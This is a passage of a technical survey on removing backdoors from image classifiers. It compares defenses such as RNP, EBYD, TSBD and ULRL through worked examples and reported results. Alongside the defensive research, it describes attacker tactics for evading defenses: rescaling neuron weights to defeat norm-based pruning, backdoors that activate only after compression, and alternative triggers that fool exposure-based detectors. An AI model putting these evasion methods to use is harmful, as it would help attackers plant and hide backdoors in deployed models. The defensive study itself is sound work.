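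A defender can also confine the repair to an existing layer. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) retrains only the final classifying layer. Ordinary gradient descent left ASRs between 93.58% and 98.27% for four attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers then multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change to the weights affects the model's output probabilities. They also penalised changes to weights that matter for clean images. ASR fell to between 0.38% and 2.64%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.4 points.

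### Are backdoor neurons really different?

ANP and FT-SAM assume that backdoor neurons stand out, either because the network's output is unusually sensitive to them or because their weights are large. The best evidence for sensitivity comes from Wu and Wang, who compared clean and backdoored models under the same perturbation limits. The backdoored models made more errors, mostly by predicting the target label. This could have been because relabelling poisoned images had made the target class larger than the others, so Wu and Wang trained a clean model on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate was close to that of an ordinary clean model. A model backdoored with SIG, whose training classes were balanced, was still unusually sensitive.

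In a related finding, Karim and colleagues reported that their backdoored models had sharper minima than clean models, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss more. On four CIFAR-10 models, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of the steepest curvature, was between 564 and 716 before repair and at most 5.14 after successful fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also changed much else, so this does not prove that lower curvature removes the backdoor.

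Wu and Wang's clean model also made errors under perturbation, though fewer than the backdoored model. They suspect that longer optimisation leads ANP to give small masks to some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor.

Some neurons contribute to both the backdoor and normal classification. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used ANP on a BadNets model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points, as one would expect if the deleted neurons also helped the network recognise genuine images of that class. The overlap depends on the attack, since target-class accuracy fell by only 1 point in the input-aware test on the same dataset.

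*InstantForget* (2026) found a similar overlap in the features of frozen models. It tested projection, which removes a single direction from the features. This direction was nearly parallel to the one the final layer uses to recognise the target class, so removing it confuses triggered images with genuine ones from that class.

A search over weights can also miss a backdoor entirely. In the earlier two-feature example, the second feature is zero in every clean input, so changing the backdoor weight does not affect the loss on clean data. ANP and FT-SAM would not detect that weight, but perturbing the input exposes it. Perturbing weights works only if clean images send some signal into the backdoor neurons. In real networks they usually do, but an attacker might try to minimise that signal.

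An attacker could give backdoor neurons ordinary weight norms without weakening the backdoor, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. This would mislead a defender who simply deleted the neurons with the largest norms. FT-SAM and ANP limit relative changes, so the rescaling does not alter the worst-case loss within their limits.

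Pruning also risks activating a backdoor if the attacker has prepared for it. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until someone compresses the model by pruning it or storing its weights at lower precision.

### Keeping the repair away from the clean task

If backdoor and clean features share weights, a defense can choose updates that do little harm to the clean task. In *UPGP*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first measure how the weights change when a model forgets a chosen set of examples. They call this change an unlearning perturbation. Perturbations generated from normal examples affected backdoor examples less than normal ones, which fits Wu and Wang's finding that a perturbed network often predicts the target label. Some two-stage methods also perturb weights to expose a backdoor.

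Li and colleagues explain the difference by the inner product between the gradients of normal and backdoor examples. When it is large, unlearning the backdoor also disturbs the main task. UPGP removes the overlap by projecting the unlearning gradient u onto the directions at right angles to the clean gradient g. For a single clean gradient, this gives

u′ = u − (u·g / ‖g‖²) g

If g = (3, 4) and u = (2, 1), then u·g = 10 and ‖g‖² = 25, so u′ = (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of u′ and g is zero, so a small enough step along u′ leaves the clean loss almost unchanged, but a larger step can still change it. If the two gradients are nearly parallel, the projection removes most of u, so UPGP cannot fully avoid the problem of shared features.

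UPGP reduced ASR by an average of 96.34 points and raised robust accuracy by 83.68 points across six attacks and two architectures. It detects and unlearns backdoor examples, so it appears to need some poisoned data, which the defenders in the other experiments here do not have.

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, apply the constraint to internal activations instead of weights. Their method penalises changes that move an image's activations towards the trigger. They designed it for both artificial patterns and semantic triggers, such as ordinary objects in a scene. Defences for language models also work with internal features, by searching for harmful changes to word embeddings.

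## Exposing a backdoor by unlearning clean behaviour

When a defender has only clean images, two-stage methods first make the model forget the normal task and then examine what remains. A defender with triggered images could instead train the model to forget the backdoor directly.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) built *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* (RNP) on this idea. RNP unlearns the clean task, trains a mask that restores it, and uses the mask to choose which neurons to prune. In *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), Li, Huang and colleagues made unlearning a separate stage that produces what they call an exposed model, whose normal behaviour is so weak that the backdoor dominates its output. In their framework, EBYD, the exposed model can be used for detection as well as pruning, and clean unlearning is one of several ways to produce it.

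### Raising the loss on clean images

Clean unlearning is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

θ ← θ + η ∇_θ L

L is the average cross-entropy on a batch of defence data and η is the learning rate, so each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss. Li and colleagues use 500 clean CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set's size), batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 and up to 20 passes.

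The process starts slowly and then speeds up. If the model gives probability p to the correct class, the gradient for that class's score has size 1 − p. At a loss of 0.1, p is about 0.905 and the gradient is about 0.095. At a loss of 2.303, p is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.9. The RNP code includes a log of one run, on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger, that follows this pattern:

| Pass | Loss on the 500 images | Accuracy on the 500 images | Accuracy on test images | ASR |
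|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 97.8% | 93.4% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 95.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 67.0% | 75.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.48 | 45.4% | 40.2% | 100% |
| 13 | 4.88 | 19.8% | 33.7% | 100% |

Unlearning took less than two and a half minutes, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered image afterwards. The model still classified a third of the test images correctly, so it had forgotten the 500 images more thoroughly than the task in general.

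Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so gradient ascent never stops by itself. Li and colleagues' printed formula for clean unlearning maximises |L − γ|, the distance between the loss L and a threshold γ, which they set to 40. Taken literally, this would lower any loss below 40, which is the opposite of unlearning. For example, a model with a loss of 0.1 is 39.9 away from the threshold, and raising its loss to 2.3 would shrink the distance to 37.7. Above 40, the formula would push the loss up without limit. Minimising the distance would instead raise the loss to 40 and hold it there.

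They describe the procedure more simply, as plain gradient ascent that stops once accuracy on the clean images falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40. Their printed algorithm reverses this condition too, so it would never start on a working model. The accuracy limit, which equals the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, usually ends the ascent. A loss of 40 means a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the correct class, so the loss limit only guards against numerical breakdown. The logged RNP run used an accuracy limit of 20% and stopped at a loss of 4.88.

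A defender can apply this rule, because it needs only clean images. But the rule gives no sign of whether the backdoor has survived.

### Why the backdoor can survive

In the earlier two-feature example, the poisoned weights are (2, 4). Gradient ascent on clean inputs lowers the first weight but, like fine-tuning, leaves the second at 4 because the second feature is zero in every clean input. When the first weight reaches 0, every clean input scores 0 and the model can no longer tell the classes apart. A triggered input from class +1 now scores −4 instead of −2, so the model assigns it the target label by a larger margin.

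Real networks share weights between the clean task and the backdoor task. Li and colleagues allow for this overlap, but argue that attackers keep a backdoor largely independent of normal behaviour so that nobody notices a loss of accuracy.

In their 2026 paper on BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues provide some support by training networks on the two tasks in sequence. When the networks learned the backdoor first, their clean accuracy then rose while the ASR stayed stable. When they learned the clean task first, they picked up the backdoor quickly without a significant loss of clean accuracy. A network can therefore learn either task without losing the other. Forgetting the clean task without losing the backdoor is a harder test, and the result depends heavily on the learning rate.

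### Reading off the target label

Li and colleagues claim that exposed models have two properties. One is backdoor feature dominance, which means that clean accuracy is low but the trigger still works. The other is backdoor label consistency, which means that the model gives the target label to any input, with or without the trigger.

The defender would not need a search to find the target label, because the exposed model would assign it to most clean images, whatever their class. Suppose the model labels 430 of 500 clean images "plane", though only 50 come from each class. "Plane" is then the suspected target label.

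Dominance does not guarantee consistency. In the two-feature example, the exposed model classifies triggered inputs as the target class but does not favour any class on clean ones. Consistency also requires clean images to activate the backdoor neurons, as they did in Wu and Wang's perturbed networks.

In the logged RNP run, the exposed model did not always predict the target label, though it may have tended to. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of each of its ten classes, so only 10% of the images belong to the target class. The exposed model classified 33.7% of the test images correctly, so it gave at least 23.7% of the test images a label other than the target.

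An all-to-all attack has a different target for each class, so there is no single target label to reveal. The backdoor may also be harder to expose at all, because it relies on the same features that clean unlearning destroys. For example, the network has to recognise a triggered 3 as a 3 to turn it into a 4. All ten image attacks in the EBYD experiments had one target label, so the experiments did not test this possibility.

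A clean model would also have a most frequent prediction after unlearning, and EBYD's algorithm returns a label for any model it receives. A defender would need to know how lopsided predictions usually are for clean models before treating lopsided predictions as evidence of a backdoor.

### What changes inside the network

Li and colleagues think of clean unlearning as suppressing the clean neurons while the backdoor neurons keep working. They expect the backdoor neurons to change most when the model later recovers its accuracy.

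The measurements by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, point to a different account. For each neuron, they add up the absolute changes in its weights:

NWC = Σᵢ |θᵢ(after) − θᵢ(before)|

A neuron whose two weights go from 0.5 and −0.2 to 0.8 and −0.3 has a score of 0.4. The researchers started from the same poisoned model and unlearned clean images in one run and triggered images in another. Across four attacks, the neurons in the last convolutional layer that changed most in one run also tended to change most in the other. If the neurons that change when the model forgets the backdoor are backdoor neurons, then unlearning clean images changes backdoor neurons a lot. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) starts from the same hypothesis.

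This is compatible with a stable ASR, because a neuron's weights can change greatly while its response to the trigger survives or grows. Lin and colleagues found that activations on triggered images rose during clean unlearning, while activations on clean images hardly changed. They suggest that the stronger backdoor response suppresses the clean one. That can't be the whole explanation, since the accuracy that collapses is measured on images with no trigger. The correlation could also come partly from neurons that change a lot under any kind of training.

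The disagreement affects whether a defender should suspect the neurons that change most during unlearning or those that change most during recovery.

### Other ways to expose a backdoor

EBYD also tests three alternatives to clean unlearning, each adapted from an existing technique.

**Confusion fine-tuning** trains the poisoned model on clean images with random labels for fewer than 20 passes. The random labels contradict the normal task, so the model forgets that task. An earlier method, in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), mixed mislabelled clean images into training on the poisoned dataset to find the poisoned examples, but it needs access to that dataset.

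Training a backdoored model on mislabelled images can isolate the backdoor or erase it, and the learning rate seems to determine which. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that training on randomly mislabelled images made models forget both the normal task and the backdoor, as they intended, since they planned to restore only the normal task afterwards. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that one pass over mislabelled images at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ cut clean accuracy by about 50 points across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 but barely changed the ASR. At 10⁻³, both fell to around zero. Xie and colleagues think the difference in learning rates explains why their result conflicts with that of *Selective Amnesia*. In their tests, shifting each label to the next class, choosing a random wrong label and spreading probability over all the wrong classes had similar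 effects.

**Pruning** removes the units that carry clean features, which is the reverse of Fine-Pruning. Li and colleagues searched in steps of 0.1 for a pruning rate that left an attack success rate of at least 90% and an accuracy of about 30%. A real defender could not run this search, because it requires the trigger.

**Adversarial weight perturbation** applies ANP's inner search to the batch-normalisation layers for one pass over the 500 images. A well-chosen perturbation lowers clean accuracy but leaves the ASR high.

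A pattern that still works after these procedures was not necessarily planted by an attacker. Xie and colleagues also found patterns that acted like triggers in networks trained only on clean data. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern worked 99.2% of the time before they trained the network on mislabelled data and 95.3% afterwards, while clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 44.8%.

### Scoring the exposure

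To compare the techniques, Li and colleagues define a backdoor exposure metric (BEM). Take the average ASR and average clean accuracy over the first t passes of exposure. Then

BEM = (average ASR − average clean accuracy) / average ASR

Suppose that over three passes the ASR is 100%, 98% and 96%, and clean accuracy is 60%, 25% and 11%. The averages are 98% and 32%, so the score is (98 − 32) / 98, or about 0.67. The poisoned models averaged 0.07 before any exposure. After it, their scores over ten CIFAR-10 attacks were:

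| Technique | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Confusion fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Pruning | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Clean unlearning's main advantage is consistency. Weight perturbation scored higher on four of the ten attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, but did much worse on a few others.

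The metric is flawed because it divides by the exposed model's own ASR. A model with an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 10% scores 0.90, the same as one with an ASR of 50% and an accuracy of 5%, even though the second model's backdoor has become half as effective. Dividing by the ASR measured before exposure would distinguish the two cases.

The highest scores also conflict with label consistency. A model that gave every CIFAR-10 image the target label would be 10% accurate and could score at most 0.90. Clean unlearning exceeded this on six attacks and scored 0.99 on three of them, which requires an average accuracy of about 1%. Those three models must also have misclassified most genuine images of the target class, so they were not giving every input the target label.

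The result depends heavily on which passes the average includes. For the logged RNP run, the formula gives 0.26 over all 13 passes and 0.66 for the last pass alone. Li and colleagues report 0.91 for clean unlearning on BadNets, with the same architecture, dataset and number of clean images. The ranking of the techniques is therefore more informative than their scores.

### What exposure adds to detection

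A better test of an exposed model is whether it helps with a task the defender cares about. STRIP tries to detect triggered images while a model is in use. It overlays other pictures on an input and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the predictions are spread over many classes. A strong trigger still works under the overlay, so the predictions stay on the target label and the entropy is low.

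Li and colleagues ran the STRIP detector on exposed models instead of the poisoned ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance. The average AUROC over ten attacks was 53.91% without exposure. It rose to 70.49% with pruning, 87.92% with confusion fine-tuning, 89.59% with weight perturbation and 90.94% with clean unlearning.

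Clean unlearning raised STRIP's AUROC most where STRIP had been ranking images the wrong way round. AUROC rose from 33.72% to 89.98% for the blended trigger and from 28.65% to 81.29% for SIG. It fell only for Adv, an attack based on adversarial perturbations, from 97.82% to 92.93%.

These results are further evidence against a strict reading of label consistency. If an exposed model confidently gave every input the target label, entropy would be low for both clean and triggered images, and STRIP could not distinguish them. The exposed model must therefore be less certain about clean images.

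Exposure also helped Neural Cleanse, which can then search for a trigger for only the suspected label. Its detection rate rose from an average of 52% across ten attacks to 100% on each. (The paper gives the first average as 68%, but its values for the individual attacks average 52%.) The rate for each attack is a multiple of 10%, which suggests few trials per attack.

Searching for a trigger for only one label is risky because the suspected label may be wrong. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also identifies the target label before recovering the trigger. When the target is uncertain, it keeps a shortlist of labels and tries a small edit to the model for each, because an edit for the wrong label leaves the backdoor working.

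Xie and colleagues use exposure to build a detector. They keep using the original model but reject an input if the exposed model assigns high confidence to the label the original predicts. Against a blended trigger, this comparison alone gave an AUROC of 96.76%. Adding a third model, fine-tuned on correctly labelled clean images, raised the average to 99.0% in their main CIFAR-10 tests.

They also showed that an attacker could weaken the detector by building an exposed model in the same way, then searching for an alternative trigger that works on the original model but not on the exposed one. On a model with a blended backdoor, such triggers had an average ASR of 68.9% over eight settings, and the detector's average AUROC dropped to 57.6%. An exposed model can therefore keep responding to the attacker's original trigger but stop responding to other inputs that set off the same backdoor.

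## Suppressing the exposed neurons and restoring accuracy

Once a model is exposed, the defender has to find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, disable them and recover the lost accuracy. There are three main designs:

| Design | What it ranks | What it disables | How it recovers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP and EBYD's Recover-Pruning | Masks trained on the unlearned model | Whole neurons | Returns to the original weights |
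| Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD) | Weight changes during unlearning | Single weights inside the most-changed neurons | Returns to the original weights, then fine-tunes with a gradient penalty |
| Unlearning and Relearning (ULRL) | Weight changes in the final layer | Output neurons with outlying changes | Returns to the original weights, then fine-tunes with a direction penalty |

All three use the unlearned weights only for diagnosis. A small layer with invented numbers can show what each rule selects. It has four neurons with two incoming weights each:

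| Neuron | Role | Original weights | After clean unlearning | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal task | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | Backdoor | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.9 | 1.4 |
| C | Both | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| D | Neither | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |

Here the backdoor neuron changes most, as TSBD and ULRL assume. RNP rests on a different assumption, discussed at the end of this section.

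### Training masks on the unlearned model

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, choose neurons by solving

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of L(m ⊙ θ_u)

where θ_u is the unlearned weights, L is the loss on the clean images, and m holds one mask value for each of the n filters, the convolutional equivalent of neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Unlearn the clean images and freeze the resulting weights.
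2. Set every mask value to 1.
3. Train only the masks, for 20 passes over the same images, to lower the loss. Keep each value between 0 and 1.
4. Go back to the original model and delete every filter whose mask is below a threshold.

Suppose the clean loss in the example has slopes of −0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 with respect to the masks of A, B, C and D. RNP's learning rate is 0.2, so each update subtracts 0.2 times the slope from the mask. If the slopes stayed the same, five updates would lower B's mask from 1 to 0.10 and C's from 1 to 0.80. A's mask would stay at 1 because that is the maximum, and D's would stay at 1 because its slope is 0. Pruning with a threshold of 0.5 would then delete B and keep the other three at their original weights.

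The masks act on whole filters because recovery that could adjust every weight could reverse the unlearning and would reveal nothing about the backdoor. Li and colleagues compared four combinations of weight-level and filter-level steps on a BadNets model. Only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery removed the trigger's features at all the depths they examined.

Unlearning is also essential. When they trained the masks on the original model instead, ASR stayed above 90% for all five attacks they tried. This fits Wu and Wang's earlier finding that masks trained only for clean accuracy never came close to zero.

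A neuron's mask falls during recovery only if weakening the neuron lowers the clean loss. The low masks on backdoor neurons may therefore mean that unlearning makes these neurons interfere with clean images, so recovery switches them off. This is simpler than Li and colleagues' explanation, which is that recovery repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the optimisation, because a neuron that helped with the clean task would keep a high mask.

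### RNP's results and its threshold

Against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, RNP cut the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, while average accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. In the same tests, ANP left an average ASR of 14.25% and I-BAU left 21.77%. The largest gap was on a feature-collision attack, which makes the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. ANP left an ASR of 74.75% on this attack, and RNP left 1.80%. RNP's highest remaining ASR was 15.24%, against the input-aware attack.

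The method also worked on three all-to-all attacks, reducing ASRs to between 1.24% and 11.56% while keeping accuracy at 90% or higher. Clean unlearning can therefore help against all-to-all backdoors, even though they have no single target label for it to reveal.

RNP deleted between 28 and 155 neurons per model, out of about 4,800. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as the results for BadNets show:

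| Mask threshold | Neurons deleted | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.39% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.84% | 95.50% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.80% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.22% | 0.20% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.92% | 0% |

Li and colleagues raise the threshold until accuracy has dropped by about two points. A defender can follow this rule, which here would give a threshold of 0.7. A defender who allowed a drop of only one point would stop at 0.65, where the trigger still works 81% of the time.

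Two later comparisons show how much the settings matter. Lin and colleagues and *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (the ULRL paper) both ran RNP on BackdoorBench models. For the eight attacks they share, the starting accuracies and ASRs are identical, so they almost certainly used the same poisoned models. The repairs turned out very differently:

| Attack | Lin and colleagues: accuracy / ASR after RNP | ULRL paper: accuracy / ASR after RNP |
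|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.81% / 24.97% | 80.17% / 0.00% |
| Blended | 88.76% / 79.74% | 70.41% / 0.00% |
| SIG | 84.48% / 98.27% | 76.64% / 0.01% |

Lin and colleagues gave RNP 250 clean images because it had failed with 2,500. In their SIG test, RNP did not change accuracy or ASR at all, so it probably deleted nothing important. The ULRL comparison used 500 clean images, and there RNP removed the backdoors but also reduced accuracy on the normal task. Neither test reproduced the balance between removing backdoors and preserving accuracy seen in the original experiments.

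More clean data can make RNP perform worse. With 5,000 images instead of 500, its accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on some attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that longer exposure to clean data leads RNP to delete clean neurons when the trigger covers the whole image.

RNP also performs worse when the attacker poisons few examples. With BadNets at 1% poisoning, it left an ASR of 5.29% and an accuracy of 84.80%. With only 250 poisoned images, ASR fell to zero but accuracy dropped to 56.32%. Accuracy also dropped by 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network.

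### Combining exposure with other repairs

EBYD's Recover-Pruning uses the same mask training as RNP but can start from any exposed model. Li and colleagues tested it on ten CIFAR-10 attacks with 500 clean images, and also tried three other repairs with and without clean unlearning first. Each cell gives average accuracy and then average ASR:

| Repair | Without exposure | After clean unlearning |
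|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.20% / 38.29% | 89.69% / 6.88% |
| ANP | 91.92% / 9.61% | 90.91% / 2.73% |
| ABL | 86.04% / 37.57% | 90.81% / 10.68% |
| Recover-Pruning | 91.04% / 7.53% | 91.40% / 1.37% |

Exposure lowered the average ASR for every repair method. The drop for fine-tuning is especially informative because fine-tuning uses no mask and deletes no neurons. It agrees with Min and colleagues' earlier result that training on clean data works much better after something forces the model away from its existing solution.

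Much of Recover-Pruning's gain from exposure comes from one attack, BadNets. The attack's ASR was 30.70% without exposure and 0.44% after clean unlearning. Over the other nine attacks, clean unlearning reduced the average ASR from 4.95% to 1.47%. The other three exposure techniques also helped, with average ASRs between 2.46% and 3.14%.

The baseline of 7.53% is surprisingly low. In the RNP experiments, training masks without unlearning left ASRs of 100% for BadNets and 90.61% for SIG. In the EBYD experiments, pruning without exposure left 30.70% for BadNets and 1.90% for SIG. A higher pruning threshold could explain the difference. Either way, the benefit of exposure looks much smaller in the later EBYD experiments.

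Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is the exception to the good results. It was designed for use during training, where it isolates suspected poisoned examples and raises the model's loss on them. Li and colleagues adapted it for finished models by reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse and then unlearning the model's response to it. After clean unlearning, this version left an ASR of 94.57% for Adv, the attack based on adversarial perturbations, compared with an average of 1.36% for the other nine attacks.

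The accuracy on the Adv model was 91.07%, so a defender would have seen no sign of failure. A poor trigger reconstruction probably caused the failure. ABL reduced the same attack's success rate to below 1% when the exposed model came from weight perturbation or confusion fine-tuning, so the backdoor was not resistant to ABL in general. Adv was also the only attack for which clean unlearning made STRIP less accurate.

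### Zeroing the weights that changed most

TSBD has no mask-training step. Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and gave it 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. It works as follows:

1. Unlearn the clean images at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ until accuracy is 10% or lower.
2. Add up the absolute weight changes for each neuron, and select the 15% of neurons with the largest totals.
3. Pool all the weights of the selected neurons. In the original model, set the 70% of them that changed most to zero.
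4. Fine-tune the model for 20 passes with a penalty on large gradients.

In the example, suppose TSBD selects half the neurons and then zeroes half their weights. It selects B, whose weights changed by 0.4 and 1.0, and C, whose weights changed by 0.2 and 0.3. The two largest changes are both in B, so TSBD sets B's weights to (0, 0) and leaves C's unchanged. If TSBD instead zeroed half the weights in each neuron, B would keep its weight of 0.2 and C would lose its weight of 0.6.

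Lin and colleagues tested this choice on four attacks. They zeroed more and more neurons until ASR was at most 0.05%, then compared accuracy before any fine-tuning. Pooling the weights left accuracy at 80.94% to 83.10%, compared with 64.20% to 78.64% for zeroing the same share within each neuron and 69.53% to 76.41% for zeroing whole neurons.

The fine-tuning stage minimises

L + λ‖∇L‖

where ‖∇L‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient with respect to the weights. Lin and colleagues added the penalty because gradients in backdoored models were larger than in clean ones during unlearning. Computing its exact gradient requires second derivatives, so they use the approximation

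(1 − α) ∇L(θ) + α ∇L(θ + r∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖)

with α = 0.7 and r = 0.05, which corresponds to λ = αr = 0.035. For example, the loss 2θ² has a gradient of 4 at θ = 1 and 4.2 at θ = 1.05. The combined gradient is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 4.14. If α were 1, this would be ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation, the method on which FT-SAM builds.

The penalty matters because fine-tuning partly restores the backdoor. In the same four models, pooled zeroing had cut ASR to 0.00%. Both kinds of fine-tuning then raised accuracy to between 90.66% and 91.61%, but ASR rose less with the penalty:

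| Attack | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| LF | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 7.60% | 1.66% |

Across eight attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, TSBD reduced the average ASR from 97.29% to 2.18%. Average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%, but only because of gains on the SIG, WaNet and input-aware models. Xu and colleagues showed that BackdoorBench under-trains the last two. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2 points on the other five models. On VGG19, the average ASR after repair was 5.06%, with a maximum of 13.29% for the input-aware attack.

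The learning rate for fine-tuning is hard to choose. At the default of 0.01, TSBD left an average ASR of 2.18%. At 0.001, average accuracy was higher, at 92.50%, but so was ASR, at 7.12%. At 0.0001, ASR was 29.33% for the blended trigger and 37.03% for LF. A defender who picked the rate with the best clean accuracy would therefore have ended up with a higher ASR. These results suggest that zeroing leaves some of the backdoor in the remaining weights, where fine-tuning at a low learning rate can reactivate it.

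### Resetting outliers in the final layer

ULRL looks for unusual weight changes only in the final classification layer, where each neuron produces the score for one class. It makes the model unlearn 500 clean images until accuracy on them falls below 20%, measures how much each output neuron's weights have changed, and restores the original model. It then resets the neurons whose weights changed unusually and retrains the whole network.

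To find outliers, ULRL uses the median absolute deviation, the same kind of statistic that Neural Cleanse applies to mask sizes. Suppose the four neurons in the example were output neurons. Their total changes are 0.2, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1, with a median of 0.35. The distances from the median are 0.15, 1.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and the median distance is 0.20. B's score is 1.05 / 0.20 = 5.25, which exceeds ULRL's threshold of 3.5. None of the others scores above 1.25, so ULRL would reset only B. (The formula printed in the paper omits the division, so the exact score is unclear.)

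ULRL gives the flagged neurons random weights and sets their biases to zero. Retraining then minimises

L + α Σ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰)

where the sum runs over the flagged neurons, wᵢ is a neuron's current weights and wᵢ⁰ its original ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. B's original weights were (0.2, 0.9). With α = 0.7, returning to that direction adds 0.7 to the loss, (0.9, −0.2) adds nothing, and (−0.2, −0.9) subtracts 0.7. The penalty therefore discourages the neuron from relearning its old response.

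In a demonstration on a blended backdoor, ULRL flagged the output neurons for class 0, which was the target, and class 6. The paper suggests that neurons for "victim" classes also change, but an all-to-one attack affects every class except the target, so this does not explain why class 6 was the only other class flagged. Resetting both neurons directly changed only 1,026 values. After eight passes of retraining, the attack success rate had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49%, and accuracy had fallen from 93.47% to 90.43%.

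Across 12 CIFAR-10 attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18, ULRL cut the average ASR from 98.18% to 1.23%, while accuracy rose from 90.05% to 90.71%. Its highest remaining ASR was 11.56%, for the label-consistent attack. In the same tests, Min and colleagues' feature shift tuning, which resets the entire final layer, left an average ASR of 11.44% with similar accuracy. This suggests that resetting only the suspicious neurons can work at least as well as resetting the whole layer, though the two methods also use different penalties.

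ULRL was less successful on VGG19, where it left an average ASR of 12.66%, with 36.93% for SSBA and 25.72% for WaNet. The researchers used different learning rates and penalties for the two networks. They report that a higher learning rate removes some of the remaining backdoors, but a defender would not know that a higher rate was needed.

The outlier test probably also depends on the attacker targeting only a few classes. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so there may be no outlier among the output neurons. The ULRL experiments included only single-target attacks.

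### Do clean neurons or backdoor neurons change most?

According to RNP, clean unlearning mainly changes clean neurons and preserves backdoor neurons. Lin et al. and the ULRL paper instead hold that backdoor neurons change most. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things.

In the RNP paper, Li and colleagues plotted a BadNets model's activations for a triggered image before and after unlearning. The response to the clean features weakened, while the response to the trigger stayed almost the same. This is evidence that the backdoor survived, but it does not show how much the weights changed.

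Lin and colleagues compared weight changes during clean and triggered unlearning. They also ranked neurons by how much their activation changed when an image carried the trigger. At every share of neurons they tested, this ranking overlapped more with the ranking by weight change than with the rankings from Fine-Pruning, ANP, RNP and a fourth method. The ULRL evidence is narrower because it covers only the final layer.

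In the example, both descriptions fit neuron B. Suppose the trigger sends a signal of 1 to B's second input, and a clean image sends 1 to B's first. Unlearning raises B's response to the trigger from 0.9 to 1.9, so the backdoor survives. It also raises B's response to the clean image from 0.2 to 0.6, which can push that image towards the target label and increase the clean loss. The ULRL paper proposes a mechanism of this kind, in which strengthening backdoor neurons is one way to make the model misclassify clean images.

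The idea that unlearning changes backdoor neurons would also explain why RNP works, though its designers give a different explanation. A backdoor neuron that had started to interfere with clean images would have a positive slope, so its mask would fall.

Li and colleagues and TSBD still disagree about which neurons to prune first if the defender skips recovery. Li and colleagues state that this defender should delete the neurons that change least during unlearning, which in the example would be D and then A, while TSBD would start with B. When Li and colleagues pruned without recovery, ASR fell to at most 7.52% on five attacks, but accuracy was only 11.82% to 40.50%. They pruned the unlearned model, which had already lost most of its accuracy, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of whether they chose the right neurons.

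The evidence for TSBD's rule is stronger. Zeroing the most-changed weights in the original model removed four backdoors while leaving accuracy above 80%. Ranking neurons by weight change instead of activation in Fine-Pruning also lowered ASR for most of the eight attacks. But zeroing lowered accuracy by roughly ten points, which shows that many of these weights also serve the normal task. A large weight change may partly indicate that a neuron is important in general. A neuron's total change also depends on how many weights it has, so a single ranking across layers would favour neurons with many inputs.

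RNP, TSBD and ULRL would all miss the backdoor weight in the earlier two-feature example, because clean images send it no signal.

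## Language models and object detectors

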